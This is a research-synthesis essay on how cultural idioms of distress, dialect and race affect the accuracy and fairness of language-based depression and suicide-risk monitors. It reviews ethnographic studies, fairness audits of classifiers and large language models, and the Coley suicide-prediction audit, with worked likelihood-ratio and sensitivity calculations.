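Re-diagnosing patients, as Arthur Kleinman did with the neurasthenia patients in Hunan, risks what he called the category fallacy, which is applying a diagnostic category from one culture in another where nobody has shown that it is valid. *Expressions of psychological distress in Sierra Leone* (2020) restates his warning that people may find the same phenomenon in two places and wrongly assume it means the same in both. The study adds that most research on post-traumatic stress outside Europe and North America has measured symptoms from a ready-made list, without asking whether they matter locally. Researchers who work this way will probably find some of the symptoms almost anywhere.

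Labels can build the fallacy into a monitor. Kaiser and colleagues describe Nicaraguan grandmothers who raise their grandchildren while their daughters work abroad. The grandmothers say they are *pensando mucho*, thinking too much. They are worried and feel abandoned, and they think the money their daughters send doesn't make up for the absence. If annotators label this as rumination, and count rumination as depression, the monitor will be scored as correct for flagging it. Its measured accuracy will look good because the same assumption produced both the feature and the label.

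The fallacy can also change how people talk. Nichter recounts research by Sharon Abramowitz in Liberia, where aid organizations reinterpreted a local condition called Open Mole as trauma or depression and treated it with drugs. Liberians soon learned to tell stories that fit the diagnosis. Chatbot users could similarly learn which phrases bring help and which bring an unwanted intervention.

### "Thinking too much"

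People in every major region of the world use some version of this phrase. Africa accounts for 43% of the publications in Kaiser's review and Southeast Asia for 30%, but these figures partly reflect where anthropologists work. The review also excluded "overthinking", many English speakers' word for the same habit. A designer therefore can't conclude from the review that Africans complain of the habit more than Canadians do.

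Speakers mostly use the phrase for rumination and worry about their circumstances. Of the 53 publications that discussed causes, 37 mentioned troubled relationships and 36 mentioned money or other structural obstacles.

The phrase "thinking too much" is associated with depression, but nobody knows how strongly. Most researchers who compared it with a diagnosis only noted that the descriptions were similar. About a fifth of the comparisons used a screening questionnaire, and in some of those, people who reported thinking too much had higher depression and anxiety scores. Among Cambodian refugees, thinking too much was one of the items that best distinguished three levels of post-traumatic stress. But those refugees were answering a researcher's question, while a monitor has to rely on what people happen to mention.

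The evidence on suicide is weaker still. In 14 of the publications, people believed that thinking too much could lead to death, including by suicide, but this is a belief about causes, not a measured rate. The link may be closer in some places than in others. *Reflechi twòp* (2014), a study in Haiti's Central Plateau, links the Haitian version to sadness, severe mental disorder, suicide and hardship.

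To learn how people use the phrase when they are well, researchers have to interview people who are not patients. Den Hertog, de Jong and colleagues (2015), in *“Thinking a Lot” Among the Khwe of South Africa*, interviewed 20 such people from a displaced and very poor community near Kimberley. Thinking a lot could last an hour or a lifetime. Some participants associated it with planning for the future or learning from mistakes. Others associated it with hopelessness and suicidal thoughts, and one described a man who killed himself while grieving for his cousin. Den Hertog and colleagues point out that they would have missed the milder uses in a clinical sample.

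They didn't count how often people used the phrase without being depressed or suicidal, and no study in Kaiser's review gives that figure for a whole population. In some groups it could be high. Almost all the participants in *Living a frozen life* (2022), a study of asylum seekers in Sweden who were not selected as patients, described overthinking and worry. The study leaves open whether this was a symptom of anything. Even if it was, a monitor can't use a phrase to find the people at greatest risk in a group where nearly everyone says it.

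According to the Khwe interviews, when a quiet friend says she is "thinking too much," the others ask her what is wrong. A chatbot could do the same, which would be much less burdensome than sending an alert.

### "Tension" in Dhaka

*Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men* (Wahid, Sarker and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how one word covers the whole range of distress. The researchers interviewed 60 men aged 18 to 29 in Bhashantek, a slum in Dhaka, who spoke Bangla but used the English word "tension". An earlier survey had sorted 824 men into classes by their answers to a short distress questionnaire, and the researchers chose interviewees from across the range: 26 from the "severely distressed" class, 23 from "distressed" and 11 from "wellness".

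Men in all three classes talked about tension. At the mild end, it was nerves before a football match or worry because a girlfriend's phone was switched off. Some men thought they needed tension to get anything done. At the severe end, men described hopelessness, loss of pleasure and being unable to work. Many had thought about wanting their lives to end, although most of these said they had no plan to attempt suicide. A few had harmed themselves or attempted suicide.

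Suppose everyone in Bhashantek uses the word. A monitor that flagged it would flag all 824 men in the survey, of whom 211 (26%) were severely distressed. Flagging men at random would give the same hit rate. A designer who used only the interviews would calculate a hit rate of 43%, but only because Wahid and colleagues oversampled the most distressed men.

The word may be a little less universal than the interviews suggest, because the researchers added questions about it after it came up throughout six pilot interviews. They didn't report how many men in each class were suicidal, so readers can't calculate how strongly the word is associated with suicidality.

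The men distinguished normal tension from "bad" or "excessive" tension, and those in the more distressed classes mostly described the latter. A monitor might therefore do better to look for words like "bad" or "excessive" than for "tension" alone. But the details that made the severe accounts alarming, such as months without working or a wish to die, would be alarming even without the word "tension". Wahid and colleagues advise against a standard tension scale, even for Bangladesh, and suggest asking each person what tension means to them and how much it affects their life.

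### Repetitive thinking in the South Asian diaspora

Designers in Britain or North America are more likely to come across a generalization about "South Asian users" than one about a single slum. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* (Rickford, Ramasawmy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 papers on people of South Asian heritage in English-speaking countries. Its three main findings are repetitive negative thinking, bodily symptoms and talk of the heart. People described thoughts that went around in their heads or repeated like a film.

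Repetitive thinking appeared in five of the 14 papers that analysed symptoms in a South Asian sample, while low mood appeared in 12. Evidence comparing these groups with White people is limited. In one interview study of 58 people, British Pakistanis were more likely than White Britons to mention too much thinking. In another, of 48 people, Sri Lankan Australians attributed their depression to "overthinking" while Anglo-Australians didn't. Rickford and colleagues suggest that trauma among migrants might explain the pattern. If so, asking what someone has been through would be better than relying on a feature tied to ethnicity.

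Four comparisons in the review recorded less suicidal thinking, or less talk of it, among South Asian participants than among White ones. One covered patients hospitalized for self-inflicted injuries, and even there the records of South Asian patients mentioned suicidal thoughts and plans less often. These patients may have been less suicidal or less willing to say so, or staff may not have asked. A monitor that relies on explicit statements could miss some of them, and a phrase list would not solve this. The review also offers no evidence that repetitive thinking would identify them instead.

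The review also can't show how often people talk this way when they are well, because it included only studies of people with depression or distress. Rickford and colleagues left "tension" off their list of symptoms because the studies described it as something like enduring stress. Their advisory panel of five people of Indian and Pakistani heritage was less sure of this distinction, saying that people in their communities sometimes speak of tension without seeing how it might relate to anxiety or depression.

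### Missing an idiom and overreacting to one

Kirmayer (2001), in *Cultural Variations in the Clinical Presentation of Depression and Anxiety*, warned that culture-specific symptoms can lead clinicians to overlook or misidentify distress. A monitor can make both mistakes.

A monitor that knows only the clinical vocabulary overlooks people who describe their distress in other words. Only one of the 60 men in Dhaka mentioned the Bangla clinical term for depression. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, health workers in rural clinics often failed to understand how patients communicated distress. *Idioms of distress, ethnopsychology, and the clinical encounter in Haiti's Central Plateau* (2012) calls this a major limitation on mental health services there.

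Some idioms are worth catching. An *ataque de nervios*, or attack of nerves, is an episode of screaming, crying and trembling that Spanish speakers in the Caribbean recognize. In a survey in Puerto Rico published in 1993, Peter Guarnaccia and colleagues found that the odds of having had suicidal thoughts were 6.2 times as high among people who had had an *ataque*, and the odds of a suicide attempt 8.1 times as high. *Association of trauma-related disorders and dissociation with four idioms of distress* (Lewis-Fernández, Gorritz and colleagues, 2010) notes that *ataques* are a marker of worse health even though they don't correspond to any single diagnosis. A monitor that ignored them because they aren't in its list of disorders would lose useful information. However, the Puerto Rico survey measured whether people had had an *ataque*, not whether they use the phrase in a message.

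A monitor raises a false alarm when it treats an ordinary complaint as a sign of danger. Some of these errors are mistranslations. Men in Dhaka say their head or brain "hangs", as a frozen computer does, to mean they are overloaded, and an English keyword list for suicide risk could easily flag the phrase. Other errors would remain even with a perfect translation, because the speaker is distressed but in no danger.

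Local knowledge can also help reviewers recognize danger. Suppose people in one country know a certain product mainly as a means of suicide, while reviewers elsewhere have never heard of it. A user who names the product and says they have bought it to end their life has disclosed a suicide plan. The designer can write a rule to flag such messages, whoever sends them, without a theory of how people in that country express sadness. The product's name alone would be weaker evidence, since shopkeepers write about it too.

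The two kinds of knowledge can differ greatly in value. The table uses the earlier example of a chatbot with 1,000,000 users, 1,500 of them at risk. The rates for each kind of message are invented.

| | A common idiom | The product, with stated intent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of at-risk users who write it | 80% | 5% |
| Share of other users who write it | 40% | 0.01% |
| Users flagged | 400,600 | 175 |
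| Flagged users who are at risk | 1,200 | 75 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.3% | 43% |

The number that matters is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(phrase | at risk) / P(phrase | not at risk)

The likelihood ratio is 2 for the idiom and 500 for the direct statement. The idiom doubles a user's estimated risk, from 0.15% to 0.3%, which might justify a follow-up question but not a call to the police. A direct statement justifies a much stronger response, although only one in 20 people at risk makes one.

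### When a phrase list would be evidence of risk

To calculate that ratio for a real phrase, a designer needs to know how often people who write in the language use it when they are at risk and when they are not. Interviews with patients can supply at most the first rate. The counts should also come from messages on the platform, because people may say "tension" to an anthropologist who asks about it but never type it to a chatbot.

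The phrase must then correlate with the outcome the monitor is supposed to detect, which is usually suicide risk, not depression. It should also help predict that outcome better than the rest of the conversation does alone. Kaiser and colleagues cite a study in Sri Lanka that met a similar standard for a different outcome. Local idioms predicted how impaired people were even after the researchers controlled for scores on standard trauma and depression questionnaires.

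Finally, the ratio has to hold across age and class. Otherwise the list will have differential item functioning within the group it was meant to help. Younger Khwe often say "stress", which some speakers equate with thinking a lot and others see as its result. New idioms also appear. *Highly Sensitive Person* (2026) reports that people in Tokyo have adopted the term in its title to talk about distress without a diagnosis. *Counting pennies, carrying stress* (2026) found that tea workers in north-eastern Bangladesh also speak of "tension", mostly about food and wages. This shows that the word is used beyond young men in Dhaka, but these workers are poor too, so a designer still couldn't assume that a Bangladeshi bank manager means the same thing by it.

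A list developed in one place can work poorly elsewhere, as an older test shows. Psychiatrists developed the Amritsar Depression Inventory in the Punjab region of India. In a study summarized by Rickford and colleagues, Kamaldeep Bhui and colleagues tried it in 2000 on 209 Punjabi and 185 White English patients in South London. It detected depression better in the White English patients, and did no better than chance among Punjabis who had lived in England for more than 30 years. A general questionnaire with no Punjabi content worked better in both groups, and it was equally accurate for Punjabis however long they had lived in England.

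Testing a phrase list properly takes a lot of people. If 0.15% of users are at risk, a designer needs about 67,000 Bangla-speaking users with known outcomes to find 100 who are at risk, and about 267,000 to find 100 in each of four equal groups by age and class. A large chatbot company might find that many for Bangla. But only about 1,700 Khwe live in the community that den Hertog and colleagues studied, and at the same rate two or three of them would be at risk. Even at ten times that rate, about 25 would be at risk, too few to estimate reliably how much more often they use the phrase than their neighbours do.

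## Fairness audits of models that detect depression from language

Cross-cultural research gives designers reason to expect that a risk monitor will miss risk in some groups more often than in others. A fairness audit, which reports a model's errors separately for each group, can show whether it does. Most published audits test models that detect depression rather than suicide risk, and most use English text by Americans. Auditors have repeatedly found racial gaps, but their size and the group that fares worst vary across datasets. In two of the most detailed audits, using information about race to build the model helped little.

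### How an audit works and where it can fail

An auditor needs to know what each person in a sample wrote, whether they were depressed, and which group they belong to. The auditor runs the model on the text, compares its predictions with who was actually depressed, and counts the errors in each group. If the model does worse on one group by more than chance would explain, the auditor looks for the cause, for example by retraining the model on a different mix of people.

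Many auditors summarize the errors as an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × predictive value / (sensitivity + predictive value)

A perfect model has an F1 score of 1. Like predictive value, F1 depends on how common depression is in a group, so it can differ between groups even when the error rates are equal. Suppose a model catches 80% of depressed people and wrongly flags 20% of the others in each of two groups. Its F1 is 0.80 in a group where half the people are depressed and 0.62 in a group where a fifth are.

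Social media datasets rarely record users' race, so auditors often infer it from names or from the words people use. Random errors in these labels make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a model detects 80% of depressed users in one group and 50% in another group of equal size. If 18% of the labels in each group are wrong, the auditor will measure a gap of about 19 percentage points instead of 30. But the errors aren't random when the labels come from words. A race classifier most easily recognizes Black users who write in a distinctively African American way, so the audit is less informative about those who don't. It may even exaggerate the gap if the depression model is less accurate on the same style.

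Audits are also weak when the smallest group contains few *depressed* people. If a model detects seven out of nine, its measured sensitivity is 78%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 94%. An auditor needs about 250 depressed people in each group to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points.

Datasets often label people as depressed based on a public statement such as "I was diagnosed with depression". Depressed people who have no diagnosis, or keep it private, end up in the comparison group. When the model correctly flags them, the audit counts them as false positives. If they are more common in one cultural group than another, this causes label bias, which the auditor can't detect from the dataset alone.

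### Two Twitter datasets

Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, ran into all of these problems. They knew of no earlier study that had measured how depression classifiers perform for different racial groups, so they audited models trained on two widely used Twitter datasets. The smaller, CLPsych, contains tweets from 2008 to 2013 by 475 people who had announced a depression diagnosis and 475 who had not. The larger, Multitask, has 1,400 people in each category, including some of the same users. Reviewers had checked that the announcements looked genuine, but nobody had verified the diagnoses. Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to receive treatment for depression, so the comparison groups may well contain more undiagnosed people of color.

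Neither dataset recorded race. Aguirre and colleagues inferred it with a classifier based on single words, which is right 82% of the time, and kept only the users it classified with more than 95% confidence. To check the labels, they also inferred race from names, and inferred race and depression from separate sets of each user's tweets. The depression models performed similarly with every method.

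White users and women were over-represented in both datasets, and CLPsych's training data contained no Hispanic men. The minority groups were so small that Aguirre and colleagues merged Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one category, "people of color".

They then trained a fairly simple model, a logistic regression that used word counts, word lists and topics. On CLPsych, its F1 was 0.77 for White women, 0.41 for women of color and 0.76 for men of color. On Multitask, men of color had the lowest score, 0.45, and women of color had the highest, 0.91. Error rates also differed between the groups, so the gaps were not just a side effect of using F1.

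The model performed worst for women of color in one dataset and best for them in the other, even though the datasets share some users. Small numbers are a likelier explanation for this than any theory about how women of color express depression. The published confidence intervals are narrow (±0.013 for the score of 0.41), but they describe an average over 100 random redraws from the same pool of users. More redraws would narrow the intervals further even though the number of women of color in the pool stayed the same.

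Aguirre and colleagues also tested whether the gap came from a shortage of data. When they trained models on equal numbers of people from each group in CLPsych, the models still erred more often on people of color than on White users. They then rebalanced Multitask, either to match survey estimates of depression among Americans or to make the groups equal in size.

| F1 on Multitask | All users | Matched to a US survey | Equal group sizes |
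|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of color | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of color | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Making the groups equal in size cut the gap in scores between White men and men of color from 0.38 to 0.20, mostly because the score for White men fell by 0.15. The score for men of color rose by only 0.03. Matching the survey raised their score more, but the scores for every other group still fell. Scores probably fell overall because the researchers had to leave out some users. It also isn't clear which survey to match, although the choice hardly affected the scores in this experiment. One survey found no racial differences in depression, and another found it 1.25 times as common among White Americans as among minorities.

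The use of "I" and "we" may partly explain the remaining gap. Earlier researchers had found that the depressed users in these datasets write more in the first person. Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among people of color in CLPsych or men of color in Multitask, so a feature that helped the model recognize depression in White users was of little use for recognizing it in these groups.

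They also gave the model each user's inferred race and gender, which made no significant difference. In a model like theirs, a race label on its own works like the *c* term in the additive formula, so it can't make the model treat "I" differently for writers of different races.

### Black and White Facebook users

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) used much better labels. The researchers recruited Americans who stated their own race, filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and shared their Facebook posts. From these volunteers they chose 434 Black and 434 White people with a similar mix of ages and genders. The two groups had written similar amounts, a median of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for White participants. The researchers also cite two studies that found measurement invariance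 for the questionnaire across racial groups, so equal scores should mean roughly equal depression.

Among White participants, those who were more depressed used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more overall, but those who were more depressed did not use them more often than those who were less depressed. The researchers also examined 23 topics, or clusters of related words, that expressed negative emotion and were associated with depression in the sample as a whole. Five, including worthlessness, self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, were associated with depression only in White participants. The other 18 showed no significant racial difference.

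If the finding about "I" is right, it supports giving the word less weight when a Black user writes it. That change would prevent false alarms among Black users who are well, but by itself it would not help the model detect more who are depressed.

Rai and colleagues then trained models on data from either White or Black participants to predict people's questionnaire scores from their posts. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

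| Model trained on posts by | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Even the best of these correlations, 0.39, is modest, because it means that the predictions account for only about 15% of the variation in scores. At 0.13, they account for less than 2%. Models that used BERT, an early language model, showed the same pattern with slightly lower correlations.

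The bottom row is discouraging for designers who want a separate model for each group. The model trained on Black users did no better for Black users than the model trained on White users, although with enough data it should learn any way of writing about depression that is specific to them. A few hundred people may be too few to learn from, but the same number of White users was enough to find a clear signal.

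### The dispute over what the Facebook result means

Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they had not measured, such as other kinds of words or tone of voice. Their paper drew two critical letters. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argued that the result may have more to do with Facebook than with Black Americans. Posts are public, and people who face prejudice have extra reasons to keep mental illness out of them. Posts also give a model less context than conversations with friends, therapists or chatbots do. De Freitas added that BERT was trained on far less text than newer models, and that Black Americans differ widely in education, income, cultural identity and how they react to racism.

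Some evidence supports the point about public posts, though it is not about race. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* cites a study in which people's text messages were more useful than their tweets for detecting depression. It also cites a study in which people with more depressive symptoms used "I" and negative words more often, but only in texts to close contacts.

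The other letter, *Large language models for depression prediction* (Wang, 2024), pointed out that the model in the table trained on Black participants' posts worked better on White participants (0.20) than on Black ones (0.13), although models usually work best on the group they were trained on. Wang thought this cast doubt on the results. But with 434 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference that small, while it is very unlikely to produce the one between 0.39 and 0.13. Wang's stronger objection was that the researchers had used BERT without fine-tuning it on depression data, so they may have missed signals that a better-trained model would have found.

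In interviews about the study, the researchers gave explanations similar to De Freitas's. In *Depression in Black people goes unnoticed by AI models analyzing language* (Otto, 2024), Rai said that stigma might keep Black people from showing signs of depression on social media, or that a model might need more data to learn the patterns. Sharath Guntuku, a senior author, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at their university, that the team did not know the exact reason, but he mentioned differences in how people use social media and how much they disclose there. Rai also referred to Black participants' "social media language" when speaking to the institute, a narrower claim than the paper's suggestion about language in general.

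The two explanations call for different designs. If Black users mainly keep distress off Facebook, a monitor that reads private conversations with a chatbot may work well for them without group-specific features. If they express it in different words, a designer has to identify those words, which Rai's separate model did not do.

### Do newer models close the gaps?

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared two models on transcripts of clinical interviews with people who had also filled in a depression questionnaire. One was Mental-RoBERTa, an older neural network already trained on mental health text, which the researchers fine-tuned on the interviews. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a large language model now several generations old, which received one labelled interview as an example.

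The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 0.5 is guessing.

| | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed participants | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| Mental-RoBERTa | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, trained for the worst-off group | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, trained with a penalty for gaps | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

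With the language model, the gap between Black and White participants reversed, and White participants fared worst. This fits De Freitas's argument, because Black participants' language did reveal depression in a private setting. Even the older network did far better than guessing for them, which suggests that the setting matters as well as the model. But the result depends on only nine depressed Black participants, and the older network detected 46% of them on average, compared with 71% of depressed White participants. The Hispanic results support almost no interpretation because only three Hispanic participants were depressed. The older network missed all three, and detecting one would have raised its sensitivity by 33 percentage points.

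The gender gap shrank in sensitivity but grew in balanced accuracy. The older network identified 53% of depressed women and 39% of depressed men, while GPT-4o-mini identified 81% and 74%, so the gap in sensitivity halved from 14 points to 7. The gap in balanced accuracy grew from about 6 points to 10. The published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 36% of the men and 23% of the women who were not depressed. For the older network, both rates were below 10%.

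Junias and colleagues tried two ways of training the older network to be fairer. One made it concentrate on whichever group it was currently serving worst. This helped the Hispanic participants a great deal, but balanced accuracy for White participants fell from 0.75 to 0.65. The other added a penalty for unequal performance:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (largest difference in loss between any two groups)

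The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and λ sets how heavily inequality counts. The network trained this way caught at least 98% of depressed people in every group, and its fairness score was close to a perfect 1. But that score compares only sensitivity, the share of depressed people caught. The balanced accuracy implies that the network also wrongly flagged about 84% of people who were not depressed, so it treated the groups equally by flagging nearly everyone.

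Changing GPT-4o-mini's instructions had little effect on the racial differences. One version listed signs of depression, including frequent use of "I", which Rai and colleagues had found uninformative for Black Facebook users. With this version and one example interview, balanced accuracy for African American participants stayed at 0.84. Another version also told the model to avoid stereotypes and treat everyone equally, but it did not reliably narrow the racial gaps. With five examples, some gaps in sensitivity shrank, but balanced accuracy often fell.

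### Dialect

Racial gaps in these models' performance may partly be gaps between dialects. African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary, so a model can perform poorly on it without any data on race. Race labels would be a poor guide to who is affected, because many Black Americans use the dialect some of the time, others never do, and some people who aren't Black use it too.

The best-known evidence comes from tasks other than detecting depression. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The problem came partly from the people who had labelled the training data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was in the dialect. Information about a group reduced errors here, but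 it went to the labellers and not to the model.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked language models to judge the writers of texts in African American English and in standard English. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English and were more likely to convict them of crimes, although the prompts did not mention race.

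Training may reinforce such habits. Developers use reward models, which score possible answers, to train language models to give answers people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American English than on White mainstream English. The models also tended to give lower scores to text in the dialect, and they gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in the dialect.

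Emotion classifiers are closer to distress monitors, and *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examines how they classify African American English. As its title suggests, the concern is that they label text as angry when it isn't. If a monitor mistook despair for anger, it might treat a person in danger as a threat to others or as merely rude.

None of these studies measured how often a monitor misses depression or suicide risk because of dialect. An auditor could measure this by having fluent speakers write the same disclosures in both dialects and comparing the monitor's scores. The test would not require knowing anyone's race, so it would avoid the problem in Aguirre's audit, where the race labels came from people's words.

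### Countries and languages

A model can also fail when it is used in another country, even if people there write in English. In *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, Abdelkadir, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected tweets by depressed users in seven countries and tested models trained on standard datasets. The models performed worse for users in the Global South than in the Global North. Pretrained language models, which are first trained on large amounts of general text, did better than logistic regression, but a clear gap remained.

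The evidence on other languages is more encouraging, at least for large models. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on eight datasets of posts about depression or suicidal thoughts, in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. The best model's F1 ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the datasets. Seven of the datasets had a published score from an earlier, specialized model, and the best language model matched or beat that score on six.

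Small models did much worse. Ministral, with 8 billion parameters, never scored above 0.31 in Spanish, where GPT-4o reached 0.84. So a company that runs its monitor on a small model to save money may serve some users far worse than tests of large models suggest. The datasets differ in platform, condition and labelling, so these scores can't show which languages a model handles best, or whether the models still do better in English, as an earlier study cited by Junias and colleagues found.

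Some designers may prefer to translate messages and run a single monitor for all languages. Raihan and colleagues tested the effect of translation by machine-translating each dataset into English and back, and scores generally fell. They report larger drops for Spanish and Arabic than for Portuguese, Russian and Bengali, but their figures don't clearly support this. When the models were prompted to reason step by step, translation lowered GPT-4o's F1 by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06. Such uniform losses are surprising for languages as different as Spanish and Thai, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both models also read text that had been translated twice, while a monitor that worked in English would need only one translation.

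### How rarely researchers check

Most research on these models can't reveal a racial gap, because the researchers don't report who is in their data. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review by Bleuze, Fort and colleagues published in *JMIR AI* in August 2026, examined 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions. Only 43 reported any demographic information about participants, and only 11 reported race, ethnicity or cultural background. About three-quarters used English text, and two-thirds used social media posts. Fifty-two of the studies mentioned representation as a concern.

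Researchers also repeatedly study the same people. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a 2026 review of depression screening, tabulates ten studies, five of which used the interview collection that Junias and colleagues audited, or its extended version. Bleuze and colleagues describe the interviewees in this collection as US veterans and people who had answered online advertisements in California. Excellent results on these interviews may not show how a model performs for depressed Hispanic people, let alone for people in other countries.

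Clinical data from elsewhere are scarce. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) lists 89 datasets, some of which contain speech, video or brain scans instead of text. More than half are from the United States or China, and none are from India or any African country. Developers would have to collect their own data to test whether a model correctly interprets "thinking too much" in Zimbabwe.

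Large chatbot companies could do better, because at a risk rate of 0.15% they would need only about 167,000 users from a group to find 250 who are at risk. But the companies usually don't know their users' race, and they rarely learn who was truly at risk. Inferring race from what users write would have the same weaknesses as Aguirre's audit. A company could instead copy Rai's method and ask volunteers to state their race, fill in a questionnaire and share their conversations, but people who hide their distress from everyone would probably be the least likely to volunteer.

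## What happens when race is added to a suicide-risk model

Rai's separate model for Black Facebook users was trained on only a few hundred people. Health systems hold records on millions of patients, usually including their race, and researchers can link these to death records. Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor (2022) report in *Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths* that most suicide-risk models built on such data already use race as a predictor, but that their developers rarely analyse its effect. That effect depends largely on how many suicides the records show in each group, and those counts may be wrong.

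### Fourteen million visits

Yates Coley and colleagues at the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute published the best-known audit in 2021. They used data on 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits by about 1.4 million patients to seven US health systems between 2009 and 2017. The models predicted whether a patient would die by suicide within 90 days of a visit. This happened to 768 patients, many of whom had made several visits in the 90 days before they died, so 3,143 visits counted as positive cases.

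The predictors included race and ethnicity, age, sex, insurance, diagnoses, psychiatric drugs, earlier suicide attempts and answers to the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Coley's team trained two models on half of the patients and tested them on the other half. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors; a selection procedure dropped those that helped too little. The other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

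| Patients | Visits in the 90 days before a suicide | Per 10,000 visits | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Race not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

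The differences in sensitivity were much larger. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of risk scores, the logistic regression flagged 62.2% of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients, but only 10.0% among Black patients. The random forest flagged 52.8% and 6.7%. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) reports that Coley had expected the random forest to perform more evenly across groups, because it can learn that a predictor relates to risk differently for patients of different races, but it didn't.

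The figures for Black patients rest on very few deaths. The confidence interval for the 10.0% figure runs from 0% to 23%, and the published percentages match three and two visits out of 30. At about four visits per death, 30 visits may represent only seven or eight people. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had 21 such visits in the training and test data combined, so the models had almost no examples from this group to learn from.

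### Why a race variable can lower sensitivity

Simple arithmetic suggests one reason why so few Black patients passed the threshold. Suppose two patients have identical records, apart from race, and the model knows that suicide followed 0.56 in 10,000 visits by Black patients and 2.65 in 10,000 by White patients. If race is the only other information it has, it will multiply the Black patient's odds by 0.56/2.65, or about 0.21. In the additive model, this is the *c* term, the one that moves every score in a group:

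*c* = ln(0.56 / 2.65) ≈ −1.55

With a threshold of 10 in 10,000, the model flags a White patient whose record implies a risk of 20 in 10,000, but not a Black patient with the same record, whose score is about 4 in 10,000. In practice the effect would be smaller, because diagnoses and prescriptions also differ between the groups and would account for part of the difference in rates.

If the recorded rates are right, the Black patient's low score correctly reflects a lower risk of suicide, and the model is well calibrated. Using the same threshold for everyone will still flag a smaller share of the Black patients who die by suicide, unless the model distinguishes them unusually well. If the recorded rates are wrong, the model's scores reproduce the error.

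Coley's method fits this explanation in some respects. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the models could use race both on its own and in combination with diagnoses, past attempts and questionnaire answers. They therefore had both the *c* term and group-specific features of the kind that represent an expression pattern (the *d* term). The AUC for Black patients also fits, since lowering every score in a group doesn't change the ranking within it. At an AUC of 0.775, flagging the top 10% of *Black patients'* visits should catch roughly 40% of those that preceded a suicide, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The models caught far fewer, so Black patients' scores were probably low overall.

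The explanation fails for the other groups. Hispanic patients' recorded suicide rate was less than half that of White patients, yet the models worked well for them. Patients with no recorded race had the highest rate of all, and the logistic regression flagged only 27.5% of their visits that preceded a suicide. The models were bad at ranking risk among these patients and among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, which a shift in scores can't cause.

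Other predictors could also have lowered Black patients' scores. According to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), Black and Native patients face barriers to mental health care and are less likely to be diagnosed when they receive it. A model will give a patient with few diagnoses and prescriptions a low risk score even if it has no information about race. All of the figures above come from models that could use race, so they can't separate its effect from that of the other predictors.

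Coley's team also tried setting a threshold within each group. According to NEI's *Suicide Risk Prediction Tools Fail Certain Populations, Including People of Color*, this raised sensitivity for some groups, lowered it for others, and could lead clinicians to intervene with people at low risk.

### Adding race, balancing it and separating by it

The cleanest way to measure a race variable's effect is to train the same model with and without it. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) did this for 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department. The models predicted hospital admission, not suicide, but the groups differed in a similar way: 43.4% of White patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 28.6% of Black patients' and 25.0% of Hispanic patients'.

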